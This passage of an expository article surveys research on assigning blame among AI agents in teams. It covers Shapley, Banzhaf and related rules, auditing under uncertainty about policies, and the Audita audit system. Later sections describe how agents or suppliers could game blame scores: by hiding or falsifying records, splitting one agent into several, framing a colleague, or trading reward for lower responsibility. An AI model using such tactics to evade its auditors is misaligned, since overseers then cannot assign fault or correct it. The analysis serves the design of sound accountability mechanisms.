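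The limit rises with team size. In the enlarged game, it is about 1.06 for four agents and 1.6 for ten, out of a maximum of 2. The original safe reward of 0.9 is therefore too low in a team of four, where the agent that switches raises its score from 0.5 to 0.59.

Even with two agents and a reward of 0.9, agent 1 minimises its blame by switching to the safe action almost completely but still making an occasional mistake. Suppose it plays the safe action with probability p and otherwise plays 0. As long as p is below 1, a better teammate could turn agent 1's mistakes to advantage, so the teammate stays pivotal and agent 1's blame is 1 − 0.45p. This blame is about 0.55 at p = 0.99 but jumps to 0.73 at p = 1, although the team earns slightly more.

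The exemption for changes in who is pivotal can also help the team. When A starts to fetch the right data, correcting A can no longer help anyone, so A stops being pivotal and its score drops from 2.29 to zero. Strict performance monotonicity would have ruled out this drop, which rewards A for improving.

### Four agents who must coordinate

Triantafyllou and colleagues compared how much blame the rules assign as a repair requires more agents. In their setup, four agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 move through a graph with an upper and a lower level, and each agent chooses a level at each of five steps. At every step but the last, the team gains 1 if the total weight on the lower level reaches a threshold, and otherwise loses 1. All four agents always choose the upper level, so meeting thresholds of 1, 7, 9 and 10 would require at least one, two, three and four of them, respectively, to switch.

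The agents face the same choice at each rewarded step, so a group can recover either the whole loss or none of it. At the four thresholds, 15, 5, 2 and 1 of the 15 non-empty groups can make the repair. The totals, expressed as shares of Δ, are calculated from the design and agree with the pattern the researchers report.

| Rule | Threshold 1 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 9 | Threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
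| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Average participation | 1 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Marginal contribution | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total blame under the marginal contribution rule drops from four times the loss to zero as soon as a second agent has to change. Average participation still assigns some blame, but its total, as a share of the loss, equals the fraction of groups that can make the repair, which shrinks quickly as more agents have to change. If all members of a team of ten must change, the total is about a thousandth of the loss.

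Average participation also separates the agents less sharply than the Shapley value does. At threshold 7, every repair needs the agent with weight 4, and the Shapley value gives that agent seven times as much blame as the agent with weight 1. Under average participation, the ratio is about 1.9. The agents with weights 3 and 4 can reach the threshold by themselves, but any agent that joins them takes an equal share of the group's blame, even though the repair did not need that agent.

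### Which property should an evaluator give up?

The next table shows which properties each rule satisfies. The first five rows restate the results of Triantafyllou and colleagues, and the last two follow from the definitions. "Weaker" means that a rule satisfies only the weaker version described above.

| Rule | Validity | Efficiency | Rationality | Symmetry | Invariance | Contribution monotonicity | Performance monotonicity |
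|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Marginal contribution | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Max-efficient rationality | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Average participation | yes | weaker | no | yes | yes | no | weaker |
| Equal split | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
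| Marginal contribution divided by n | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Efficiency seems the least harmful property to give up when agents, or the people who build them, will adapt to the scores. An incentive depends on how a score changes with the policy, not on the score's level. Someone outside the team can also absorb the difference between the total loss and the blame assigned. For example, an operator who bills suppliers for blame can bear the unassigned part of a loss itself, much as Holmstrom's principal keeps what the team doesn't receive.

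Work on designing rewards for groups of agents supports this up to a point. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that some rewards that pay out less than the full total have better guarantees than a standard method of proof can establish, so the method misleadingly suggests that paying out less can never improve the guaranteed result. According to *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (2014), a rule that pays out the exact total can guarantee a stable outcome in every game of a broad class only if it is a weighted form of the Shapley value. Marginal-contribution rules also guarantee stability there, without paying out the exact total. But in the setting of *Compensation Design* (2026), where agents have private costs of taking part and payments must stay within a budget, Shapley payments may leave no stable outcome in which every agent settles on one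 definite choice.

Performance monotonicity matters little to an investigator who explains a past failure once, to people who can no longer change their conduct. The Shapley value is more useful in that case because it accounts for the whole loss. It is also more useful to a customer who must recover the whole loss from the suppliers alone. Invariance is hard to give up wherever blame carries a penalty, because it is unfair to penalize an agent that could have changed nothing. This objection is weaker in training, where developers routinely give every agent the same team reward.

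If the repair needs several agents, the scaled marginal contribution rule gives no useful result, even though it has almost every property in the table. So counting properties is a poor way to choose a rule. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best, and they warn that applying a general analysis like theirs without further justification could harm the agents that are blamed.

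Triantafyllou and colleagues returned to the subject in 2022, citing the earlier results but studying degrees of responsibility for one particular outcome instead. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) builds on that approach. These degrees have no fixed total to match, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to them. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) repeats a related criticism of the Shapley value, that agents who contribute more to a task may receive more blame.

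## What happens to blame when the agents' policies are only roughly known?

All the blame rules assume that the behaviour policy πᵇ is known, but a log records only the actions the agents took in the states they visited. If a checker reread 6 of the last 20 reports, an auditor can guess that it rereads about a third of them, but can't distinguish a rate of 30% from 40%, and learns nothing about situations that never came up. Access to the agent solves only part of the problem. To measure a language model's probabilities, the auditor would have to run it many times in every state, and the supplier may have replaced the model since the failure.

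### Uncertainty sets

Triantafyllou and colleagues represent the auditor's knowledge of the agents' policies with an uncertainty set, P(πᵇ). For each state, the set contains every way of choosing actions that the auditor cannot rule out, such as those inside a confidence interval calculated from the logs. The idea comes from work on robust Markov decision processes, where the uncertainty is usually about how the world responds to actions. Here the auditor knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly and is unsure only about the agents' policies.

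The set is defined separately for each state, so it includes every combination of plausible behaviours across states. Even if an auditor is sure that a checker is either strict everywhere or lax everywhere, the set will also contain checkers that are strict in some states and lax in others. Treating the states separately makes the calculations manageable but overstates the auditor's uncertainty.

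The guarantees below hold only if the true policy is in the set, which is hard to ensure when the set consists of many separate intervals. The four-agent graph task has 66 states, so an auditor would need 264 intervals, and at 95% confidence about 13 would not contain the true value. To be 95% sure that all 264 are right, the auditor would need roughly 99.98% confidence in each one, and therefore much wider intervals or much more data.

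### Blackstone consistency

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Triantafyllou and colleagues turn this principle, known as Blackstone's ratio, into a property of blame rules. Let βᵢ be the blame that a rule would give agent i if the auditor knew all the policies, and β̂ᵢ the blame it gives on the basis of the uncertainty set. The uncertain version is Blackstone-consistent if

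β̂ᵢ ≤ βᵢ

for every agent, in every decision problem, whatever the true policy and the uncertainty set. So no agent gets more blame because the auditor is short of information.

Blackstone consistency compares the blame a rule assigns under uncertainty only with the blame the same rule would assign if the policies were known. A Blackstone-consistent Shapley value never exceeds the ordinary Shapley value, but it can still penalise an agent for improving if the ordinary value does. A rule that always assigns zero blame is also Blackstone-consistent.

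### Three estimates of Shapley blame

Suppose again that a report is worth 10 if both the writer and the checker are careful, and nothing otherwise. The writer is careful with probability w and the checker with probability c, independently, so the team earns 10wc on average. Correcting the writer alone would raise this to 10c, correcting the checker alone to 10w, and correcting both to 10. The Shapley scores are then

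- writer: ½(10c − 10wc) + ½(10 − 10w) = 5(1 − w)(1 + c)
- checker: ½(10w − 10wc) + ½(10 − 10c) = 5(1 − c)(1 + w)

The writer is careful half the time, and the auditor knows this. The checker is careful 40% of the time, but the auditor has seen only 20 reports, of which the checker handled 6 carefully. The auditor estimates this rate at 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 50%. The team actually loses 8.

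| Method | Writer | Checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True policies | 3.50 | 4.50 | 8.00 |
| Point estimate | 3.25 | 5.25 | 8.50 |
| Best-performing plausible policy | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.50 |
| Each agent's lowest plausible blame | 2.75 | 3.75 | 6.50 |

The simplest method puts the point estimate into the Shapley formula as if it were correct. Here, it assigns the checker 0.75 too much blame, and the total blame exceeds the real loss by 0.5.

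The second method assumes the plausible policy with the highest return, which here means a checker that is careful half the time. The true policy is also in the plausible set, so its return can't be higher, and the assumed loss can't exceed the real one. Shapley scores always add up to the assumed loss, so their total is valid. But the writer's blame is 3.75 instead of 3.50, because a careless writer wastes more value when the checker is more careful. Assuming a more careful checker therefore increases the writer's blame.

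The third method makes a separate assumption for each agent. It calculates agent i's Shapley blame under every plausible joint policy and gives the agent the lowest result. The writer's score comes from a policy in which the checker is careful 10% of the time, and the checker's score comes from one in which it is careful 50% of the time, so no single policy could produce both. Because the plausible policies include the actual one, neither score can exceed the agent's true Shapley blame, and the total is valid as well. However, this method leaves 1.5 of the loss unassigned, compared with 0.5 under the second method.

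Among these methods, only the third is Blackstone-consistent. It also assigns less blame to agents that are harder to observe. Suppose the checker, like the writer, were careful half the time. With full information, each would get 3.75. But if the auditor knew only that the checker is careful between 30% and 70% of the time, the third method would give the writer 3.25 and the checker 2.25.

### Making the lowest blame computable

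Finding an agent's lowest plausible blame is hard because the same plausible policy has to apply to every hypothetical team in the Shapley formula, and the corrected agents in each team respond to it as well as they can. Standard methods for robust decision problems minimise or maximise one return at a time and don't handle a combination of returns from different teams.

Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound. For each group S without agent i, they find the lowest plausible return after correcting both S and i, and subtract the highest plausible return after correcting S alone. They then sum these differences using the usual Shapley weights. No difference exceeds the true one, so the result is still Blackstone-consistent, but it assigns even less blame.

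In the example, the writer's first difference is the gain from correcting the writer alone. The lowest plausible return with a careful writer is 1, if the checker is careful 10% of the time. The highest plausible return with the actual writer is 2.5, if the checker is careful 50% of the time. The difference is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, although correcting an agent can never actually lower the return. It is negative because the two returns assume different checkers. The writer's other difference is 10 − 5 = 5, so its blame is ½ · (−1.5) + ½ · 5 = 1.75, half of what it deserves under the true policies. The checker's blame stays at 3.75, and the total falls to 5.5.

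The researchers make a second simplification for teams of more than two agents. The original set contains only policies under which the agents choose their actions independently. The researchers drop this condition and limit only the probability of each joint action, so the enlarged set also includes policies under which the agents coordinate. They could avoid this step in the two-agent grid task. On the four-agent graph, they could avoid it for the highest returns, because each agent has only two actions, but not for the lowest.

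An adapted form of dynamic programming then solves each problem, updating the value of every state until the values settle. The lowest returns require a linear program in every state at every round. These are the approximate running times on the researchers' laptop, in seconds:

| Shapley calculation | Grid, two agents | Graph, four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Policies known | 0.45 | 2.0 |
| Point estimate | 0.46 | 2.0 |
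| Best-performing plausible policy | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| Lower bound for each agent | 1.5 | 92 |

The best-performing policy requires only one robust optimisation, whereas the lower bound requires separate ones for each group. The number of groups doubles with every extra agent, so the factor of 46 on the graph would probably be much larger for a team of ten. The size of the uncertainty made little difference to the running times.

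### How the estimates did in simulation

To test the estimates, Triantafyllou and colleagues added errors of controlled size to known policies. In each state, they drew an estimate at random within a distance ε_max of an agent's true action probabilities. A distance of 0.1 means the estimate shifts at most ten percentage points of probability from some actions to others. The uncertainty set contained every policy within the same distance of the estimate. They ran the experiments with ten random seeds and report running times for error levels of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 on the grid, and 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10 on the graph.

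In the grid task, only the steering agent's policy was uncertain. In the graph task, the team earned a reward when two agents were on each level. With a fixed probability, each agent repeated its last choice when the levels were balanced and moved to the emptier level when they were not. These probabilities were 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so the agents ranged from fully reliable to fairly poor.

The point estimate typically gave some agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the error. The example of the writer and checker suggests why this is common. If the checker is careful 40% of the time, a sample of 20 reports contains 8 careful checks on average. If the sample contains fewer than 8, the point estimate gives the checker too much blame, and if it contains more, the writer gets too much. Neither gets too much only when the sample contains exactly 8, which happens 18% of the time.

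The method that assumes the best-performing policy kept total blame within the actual loss, but it still gave individual agents too much blame. The lower bound never gave an agent too much blame, as the theory requires, but it assigned less and less blame as the error in the estimated policies grew.

The researchers also built Blackstone-consistent versions of the other rules and measured the total difference, across all agents, between their scores and the scores with full information. Average participation, which divides each group's possible gain among its pivotal members, had the smallest difference. The Shapley value had a larger difference but assigned more blame in total. So did the Banzhaf index, though less clearly. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, even when the errors in the policy estimates were small.

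Triantafyllou and colleagues see a general tension between assigning a lot of blame and being robust to uncertainty. Some of this tension comes from the robustness measure, which counts absolute differences. A rule that assigns little blame can lose less of it, and a rule that always assigns zero would score perfectly.

The zeros may also result more from the lower bound than from the rules themselves. With known policies, the writer in the example scores 2 under marginal contribution. The lowest score consistent with the auditor's interval is 0.5, but the lower bound is −1.5 because it again assumes two different checkers. Max-efficient rationality never assigns an agent more blame than marginal contribution does, so its scores also fall to zero. Both rules might look less fragile if scores were based on the exact minimum.

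In all these tests, the uncertainty set was built to contain the true policy, and the estimates came from random disturbances instead of logs. The experiments therefore can't show how often an auditor with real data would break the guarantee.

### Properties that survive approximately

How much of a rule's good behaviour remains under uncertainty depends on how close its scores stay to those with full information. Suppose that

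|β̂₁ − β₁| + … + |β̂ₙ − βₙ| ≤ ε

for every decision problem, policy and uncertainty set. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that if the original rule has validity, efficiency, rationality, symmetry or invariance, the uncertain version has the same property up to an error of ε. For example, the total blame of a valid rule can't exceed the loss by more than ε. The writer and checker with identical behaviour illustrate symmetry. Their scores of 3.25 and 2.25 differ from the full-information scores by 2 in total, and from each other by 1.

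The error is up to 2ε for contribution monotonicity and performance monotonicity, because these properties compare an agent's blame in two situations, and the estimate can be too low in one and too high in the other. An agent that improves its policy could see its blame rise by as much as 2ε, even under a rule that never penalises improvement when the policies are known. The limit is ε for a Blackstone-consistent version of the rule, because it never overestimates blame.

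The theorem offers limited reassurance because ε has to cover every uncertainty set the auditor might have. If the auditor knows so little that the team could plausibly be perfect, the lowest plausible Shapley blame is zero for every agent, whatever the real loss. So ε can be small only if the auditor's uncertainty is small.

### The advantage of being hard to observe

Under-blaming weakens penalties, so Triantafyllou and colleagues see a trade-off between protecting agents from unjust blame and giving them a reason to behave well. The formula for the lowest plausible blame implies a more specific problem, which they don't discuss. Greater uncertainty widens the set of plausible policies, so the minimum blame over that set can fall but never rise. An agent can therefore lower its score by making the auditor less certain, without changing its performance.

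The table shows how the scores in the example change as the auditor's interval around 30% widens. The checker is careful 40% of the time throughout.

| Plausible rates for the checker | Writer's lowest blame | Checker's lowest blame |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (known) | 3.50 | 4.50 |
| 10% to 50% | 2.75 | 3.75 |
| 0% to 60% | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 0% to 80% | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0% to 100% | 2.50 | 0 |

With the 20-report sample, the checker gets the same blame score as a checker that is careful half the time. It could have earned that score by rereading more reports, but the auditor's uncertainty gives it the same reduction without that extra work. Careless agents can gain the most from this uncertainty because they start with the most blame. The writer benefits too, so it has no reason to press for better records of the checker's work.

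This can happen without anyone deliberately hiding anything. A supplier that updates its agent every week leaves the auditor with little data on any one version. An agent that splits its work into many rarely repeated states has the same effect, since the auditor needs observations in each state. Training that rewards low blame could favour such behaviour. Removing or falsifying records achieves the same result more directly.

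The argument compares one set of plausible policies with a larger set that contains it. In practice, a smaller sample also changes the estimate and can by chance raise an agent's score. Suppliers may have other reasons to be open, such as customers refusing to buy agents they can't inspect. No experiment has tested whether agents or their developers respond to this incentive.

Using the highest plausible blame instead would reverse the incentive but punish the wrong agents. With the interval of 10% to 50%, the checker would get 6.75 and the writer 3.75, so the writer would get extra blame because the auditor knows too little about the checker. The total would be 10.5, more than the report is worth. The point estimate gives better incentives in this example. The checker's score falls by the same amount for every percentage point of care, so fair samples of any size give the right score on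 average. A small sample makes the score noisier but doesn't lower its average. An unlucky sample could still give an agent too much blame in a single audit. An operator could also set the same logging requirements for every agent in advance, so that agents and their suppliers couldn't choose how much to log.

### Later methods for a single run

More recent work starts from the log of one failed run instead of the average return. This requires more information about the agents' policies, because to work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently, an auditor has to know how every agent would have behaved in situations that never arose.

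*Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) assigns degrees of responsibility in teams whose members each see only part of the state. It uses a causal model in which every action is a fixed function of a hidden random draw and what the agent knows. The model has to include each agent's policy and how that agent updates its information. An auditor who also knew the draws could replay the run with the same draws but one or more actions changed, using a tree search to look for the smallest changes that reverse the outcome.

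When the draws were known, the search worked well on losses in three team card games. In a version of euchre with ten cards per player, it found the exact degrees within 420,000 simulated steps, while an exhaustive search needed more than 10 billion on some games. Real logs don't contain the draws, so the method samples draws that fit the log and averages the resulting degrees. With ten samples per game, every agent's degree was within 0.25 of the truth in more than 75% of runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. In many games the result stayed inexact even after the search had solved most of the sampled cases. More computing time can't fix this, because too many different draws fit the log. Averaging also doesn't provide Blackstone's protection against excessive blame, because an average over possible cases can easily be higher than the true degree.

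The method that Triantafyllou and colleagues published in 2025 splits an action's counterfactual effect between the later decisions and the changing state. It similarly needs one observed run and a causal model that includes the policies, and it must query the agents again for every new situation in a replay, so an auditor with only the logs could not use it. In one experiment, where a language model gave instructions to two other agents, running the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to simulate a replay.

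More than one causal model can fit the agents' policies, even when those policies are known exactly, so the decomposition also assumes noise monotonicity. Under this assumption, the possible results of each event can be ordered so that a higher random draw never leads to a lower result. Any set of policies is compatible with the assumption, but it restricts the answers to "what if" questions. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind often fail in practice. They suggest calculating bounds on the effects instead, although the agents' scores might then not add up to the whole effect.

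They also consider what the agents themselves could have known. In the sepsis case, the clinician could be expected to foresee how a treatment would affect the patient, but perhaps not how the AI would respond later, especially if the clinician had never worked with that version of the model. Excluding the effect that came through the AI's responses would reduce the clinician's blame for the action to 73.5% of the total. An agent's uncertainty about its colleagues would then lower its blame, just as the auditor's uncertainty does under Blackstone consistency, so the agent would have less reason to find out how its colleagues behave.

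## How can an agent lower its own blame, or raise another's, on purpose?

Gaps in the record can lower an agent's score unintentionally, and an ordinary choice of policy can shift blame to another agent. An agent, or a supplier acting for it, can also change the scores deliberately. It can change only what the agent would have done in other circumstances, or it can change what the agent does, how many agents it appears to be, or how much another agent's conduct matters.

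### Being ready to do it again

Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, an assassin who would have used a second opportunity if he had missed is half as responsible as one who acts the same way but would not have tried again. Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) explain how this follows from the way the measure counts actions.

The measure divides each small set of actions that would have had to change into a cause and a contingency, which is the condition under which changing the cause would have made a difference. If the cause contains |A| actions, m of them by agent i, and the contingency contains |W| actions, agent i's degree is

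m / (|A| + |W|),

and the agent gets the highest value that any cause gives it. The assassin's first act of poisoning is the cause. Undoing it saves the victim only if he also refrains at the second opportunity, so the contingency contains one action and his degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

The paper's correction leaves the agent's own actions out of the contingency. If w of those actions are agent i's, the formula becomes

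m / (|A| + |W| − w),

which gives the assassin 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. The corrected degree is also a weighted average over all causes and their contingencies, instead of the highest value. An agent can no longer lower its degree by adopting a policy under which more of its own actions would have had to change.

This works only if both opportunities belong to the same agent. If a second assassin stands by, ready to poison the water if he finds it clean, the contingency includes another agent's action, so w is 0 and the first assassin's degree is 1/2 again. The second assassin's degree is 0 because nothing he did caused the death. An organisation that employs both assassins therefore regains the reduction by splitting the job between them.

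Averaging can also lower an agent's degree. Suppose an assassin can choose between a poison with no antidote and one whose antidote the victim's bodyguard carries, and the bodyguard does nothing in either case. With the first poison, the poisoning is the only cause, and the assassin's degree is 1. With the second, the bodyguard's inaction is also a cause. If both causes have equal weight, the assassin's degree falls to (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, whereas Chockler and Halpern's measure would keep it at 1. The lower score is defensible because the bodyguard did fail, but it gives the assassin a reason to prefer the poison with an antidote.

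The scores also depend on which actions count as causes. Under the traditional but-for test, a cause is a minimal set of actions without which the outcome would not have occurred. For the determined assassin, that set is poisoning the water the first time and leaving it alone the second. Triantafyllou and colleagues object that he left the water alone only because it was already poisoned. They count an action as part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the changed course of events, a condition they call counterfactual eligibility.

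In another of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin sees this and poisons the wine. A widely used definition by Halpern and Pearl counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death because, with the assassin's choice held fixed, an antidote in the wine would have worked. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. The researchers exclude such causes by requiring the cause and the contingency together to be minimal. This rules out the bodyguard's choice because the assassin's action is enough to explain the death by itself.

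They measured how often the older definitions violate these two conditions in a team version of the card game Goofspiel. Two teams of two players hold cards numbered from 1 to N. Each round reveals a prize card, and the team whose two cards have the higher sum wins the prize card's value in points. For each N from 4 to 8, the researchers analysed 50 games that one team had failed to win. When N is 6, that team takes 12 actions per game. In about half or more of those games, Halpern and Pearl's definition wrongly counted at least two of the 12 actions as parts of causes, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. Correcting the violations changed the two agents' degrees of responsibility by a combined maximum of between 50% and 112%, depending on how responsibility was calculated.

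Those percentages are the highest across all the games, chosen to show how unfair the errors could be. The players followed fixed rules and never tried to reduce their responsibility, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent could gain by manipulating its score.

For one five-round draw, the paper lists 19 combinations of cause and contingency through which the agents could have won. As the methods use more of this information, most of the responsibility shifts from one agent to the other. An agent or supplier with a say in the choice of method could therefore lower its responsibility score without changing its behaviour.

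### Giving up reward for a lower score

Mu and Najib model agents that are willing to pay for a lower score. Their agents have separate rewards, unlike the teams considered so far, and each one maximises

uᵢ = expected reward − λ · responsibility,

where λ is the weight it gives to responsibility. To calculate responsibility, they ask how likely the bad outcome would be if the members of a group kept their strategies and everyone else did their best to prevent it. The Shapley value then divides the avoidable part of the probability.

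The paper's example of two cars at a snowy junction shows the trade-off. The first car gets a payoff of 3 for braking and 2 for driving on, and the second gets 1 for braking and 3 for driving on. In a crash, the first car loses 3 and the second loses 1. The values below follow from these payoffs, the chances of stopping and the paper's definition of responsibility.

| First car | Second car | Crash probability | First car's reward | Second car's reward | First car's responsibility | Second car's responsibility |
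|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| brakes | brakes | 0.12 | 2.64 | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| brakes | drives on | 0.20 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 0 | 0.08 |
| drives on | brakes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0 |
| drives on | drives on | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The first car always does better by braking. If it brakes, the second car can reduce its own responsibility by 0.08 by braking too, but this lowers its reward by 1.92, so it brakes only if λ is above 24. At any lower λ, in equilibrium the first car brakes and the second drives on despite the added responsibility. Mu and Najib report a different equilibrium, in which the cars brake with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. Their result depends on a formula that gives the pair a value of 0 when neither brakes, although an earlier example in the same paper gives that case a value of 1.

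The second car may be right to drive on. Its braking lowers the probability of a crash by only 0.08, which justifies the lost reward only if the harm to everyone else from a crash exceeds 24. Setting λ equal to that harm would therefore give the second car the right incentive, as long as the first car brakes. If the first car drives on, braking by the second lowers the probability of a crash by 0.40 but its own responsibility by only 0.24, because the Shapley value gives half its weight to the case where the first car brakes. The same λ then penalizes the second car too little for driving on.

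In a team with a shared return, an agent may prefer a worse policy if λ is too high. In the earlier example, the plain report earned the team 1, while the elaborate report earned 0.5 and reduced agent 1's Shapley blame from 0.5 to 0.25. Agent 1's utility is 1 − 0.5λ for the plain report and 0.5 − 0.25λ for the elaborate one, so it chooses the elaborate report only if λ is above 2. In the safe-action game, an agent that can only choose between action 0 and the safe action refuses the improvement if λ is above 9. The Shapley value's bad incentives matter less for an agent that also cares about the team's result. Under a performance-monotonic rule, no positive λ can make a worse policy more attractive.

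Mu and Najib prove that, when the outcome is reaching or avoiding certain states, a computer can find equilibria of this kind using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the game, though this does not guarantee a short running time.

### Splitting one agent into several

Suppose a wrong report goes out unless the writer or the checker is careful. Both are careless, and the team loses Δ. Either could have prevented the whole loss, so the Shapley value assigns each of them Δ/2 of the blame.

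The checker's supplier replaces it with two agents, a reader meant to look for errors and a gatekeeper meant to stop a report if the reader finds any. Neither does its job, so the team behaves exactly as before. The checker could have stopped a faulty report alone, but now both agents would have to change. If only the reader were corrected, the gatekeeper would ignore its findings, and if only the gatekeeper were corrected, it would have no findings to act on.

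The writer completes the repair in four of the six orders of correction, those where it does not come last. Its Shapley blame rises to 2Δ/3, and the reader and the gatekeeper get Δ/6 each. The supplier has reduced its share of the blame from a half to a third and shifted the difference to the writer.

Under the Banzhaf index, the supplier gains nothing. The reader is decisive only if the coin tosses select the gatekeeper and not the writer, which happens a quarter of the time. The gatekeeper is likewise decisive a quarter of the time, so each gets Δ/4, and together they get Δ/2, as the checker did.

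This is an instance of a general property of the Banzhaf index, known as 2-efficiency: two agents' scores always add up to the score that they would get as a single merged agent. To prove it, let j and k be the two agents and i the agent that results from merging them. For any group S of the other agents, the Banzhaf formula contains two of j's marginal contributions,

(Δ_{S∪j} − Δ_S) and (Δ_{S∪j∪k} − Δ_{S∪k}),

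and two of k's,

(Δ_{S∪k} − Δ_S) and (Δ_{S∪j∪k} − Δ_{S∪j}).

When we add all four, Δ_{S∪j} and Δ_{S∪k} cancel, which leaves 2(Δ_{S∪j∪k} − Δ_S). Correcting both j and k is the same as correcting i, so this is twice i's marginal contribution to S. Counting j and k separately instead of as i raises the number of agents from n to n + 1, which halves the weight of each contribution from 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ to 1/2ⁿ. This cancels the factor of 2, so βⱼ + βₖ = βᵢ. The proof fails for the Shapley value because S and S ∪ k differ in size and generally have different weights, so the terms don't cancel.

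2-efficiency keeps the supplier's total Banzhaf blame the same when it splits the checker in two, but the writer's blame still rises from Δ/2 to 3Δ/4, because the writer is now decisive unless both the reader and the gatekeeper change. A supplier can thus raise a colleague's Banzhaf score by splitting its own agent, even if its own total doesn't change. 2-efficiency also doesn't cover splits into more than two parts. The next table shows the scores when the supplier divides the checker into more parts, all of which would have to change.

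| Parts | Supplier's Shapley blame | Writer's Shapley blame | Supplier's Banzhaf blame | Writer's Banzhaf blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50Δ | 0.50Δ | 0.50Δ | 0.50Δ |
| 2 | 0.33Δ | 0.67Δ | 0.50Δ | 0.75Δ |
| 3 | 0.25Δ | 0.75Δ | 0.38Δ | 0.88Δ |
| 5 | 0.17Δ | 0.83Δ | 0.16Δ | 0.97Δ |
| 10 | 0.09Δ | 0.91Δ | 0.01Δ | 1.00Δ |

With k such parts, each part can be decisive only if the coins select all the other parts, so the supplier's total Banzhaf score is k/2ᵏ⁻¹ times its original score, regardless of the rest of the team. Splitting into three parts cuts the score by a quarter. With five or more parts, the supplier avoids more blame under the Banzhaf index than under the Shapley value.

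The other rules don't reliably resist splitting either. Under the marginal contribution rule, the supplier's blame drops from Δ to zero once its agent is split in two, since neither part could have saved the report alone. Average participation lowers the supplier's total from 0.50Δ to 0.38Δ. An equal split of the loss raises it to 0.67Δ, because the supplier now owns two of the three agents. In their 2021 paper, Triantafyllou and colleagues define the properties of blame rules for a fixed number of agents, so none of them covers splitting.

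Under the Shapley value, splitting one agent into two can also raise its supplier's blame. If both the writer and the checker had to be careful to save the report, and one of them is split into two parts that must both change, then all three agents have to change. Each gets Δ/3, so the supplier's share rises from a half to two thirds. In a random order of correction, the supplier's correction now takes effect only when the later of its two parts comes up, which is later on average than a single agent would come up. Splitting therefore lowers the supplier's blame if its correction is worth less after others have changed, and raises it if the correction is worth more. If changing either part alone would be enough, the correction takes effect when the earlier part comes up, and the effects on blame are reversed.

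A council member who votes under two names and a seller who offers the same dataset twice are both trying to raise their scores, whereas an agent avoiding blame wants a lower one. Suppose two members hold two votes each and a motion needs all four. Each member has a Shapley power of 1/2. If one member splits its votes evenly between two names, all three voters must agree, so each has a power of 1/3 and the member's total rises to 2/3. If the motion needs only two votes, the same split lowers the member's total to 1/3. Whether a false name raises or lowers its user's score therefore depends on the number of votes required.

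Copying data pays more reliably under the Shapley value than under the Banzhaf index. If two sellers hold the same data and the buyer needs it once, each gets half its worth. If one seller offers a second copy under another name, it holds two of the three identical copies and its Shapley share rises to two thirds. Under the Banzhaf index, its total stays at a half with two copies and falls to three eighths with three. This protects a buyer of data by making further copying unprofitable, but in blame attribution, where a supplier wants a low total, it makes larger splits attractive.

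An evaluator can prevent all of this by scoring each supplier's agents as a single agent. This requires knowing who owns each agent, and it doesn't show which of a supplier's agents needs repair. The evaluator could run a separate calculation, with no penalty attached, to find that out.

### Framing a colleague

One agent can raise another's blame by acting so that the other's ordinary action becomes decisive. The other agent's marginal contributions actually increase, so the game-theoretic rules give it a higher score, even if everything in the log is true. Du and Chen (2026) prove in *Audita* that authentic conduct can make a rule-following agent a true cause of harm, and that no protection of the record can prevent this.

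Audita is a system for auditing incidents among language-model agents, robots and human supervisors. Each participant signs its messages with a private digital key. In each message, the participant lists the earlier messages it is responding to and states the change the message is meant to bring about. The system seals the messages in batches so that anyone can detect whether one was later altered or deleted.

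After an incident, the auditor defines the harmful outcome and traces the chain of messages that led to it. It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the rest by the size of the cause and its contingency, much as Chockler and Halpern do. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, can also be a cause, so a participant can't escape responsibility by staying silent. The auditor then reruns the incident without the supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by an agreed margin.

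This grade measures only causal involvement. To judge culpability, Du and Chen borrow the structure of negligence law, which requires duty, breach, causation and harm. A participant is culpable only if it broke a declared duty and was causally involved. Each duty must be a rule that a computer can check from the participant's own verified messages, its failures to send required ones, and the inputs it acted on. For example, an agent that combines other agents' answers must do so by the declared method, and an agent that solves a problem must give the answer its own working leads to. Statements by others about a participant do not count as evidence against it.

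An agent that fulfilled its duties therefore can't be found culpable, whatever the other agents do. Du and Chen acknowledge that this theorem holds "by careful construction", since they define culpability so that only an agent's own conduct can establish it. The verdict clears such an agent of any breach but may still record a high degree of involvement, so the theorem protects the agent's reputation only if people read the whole verdict.

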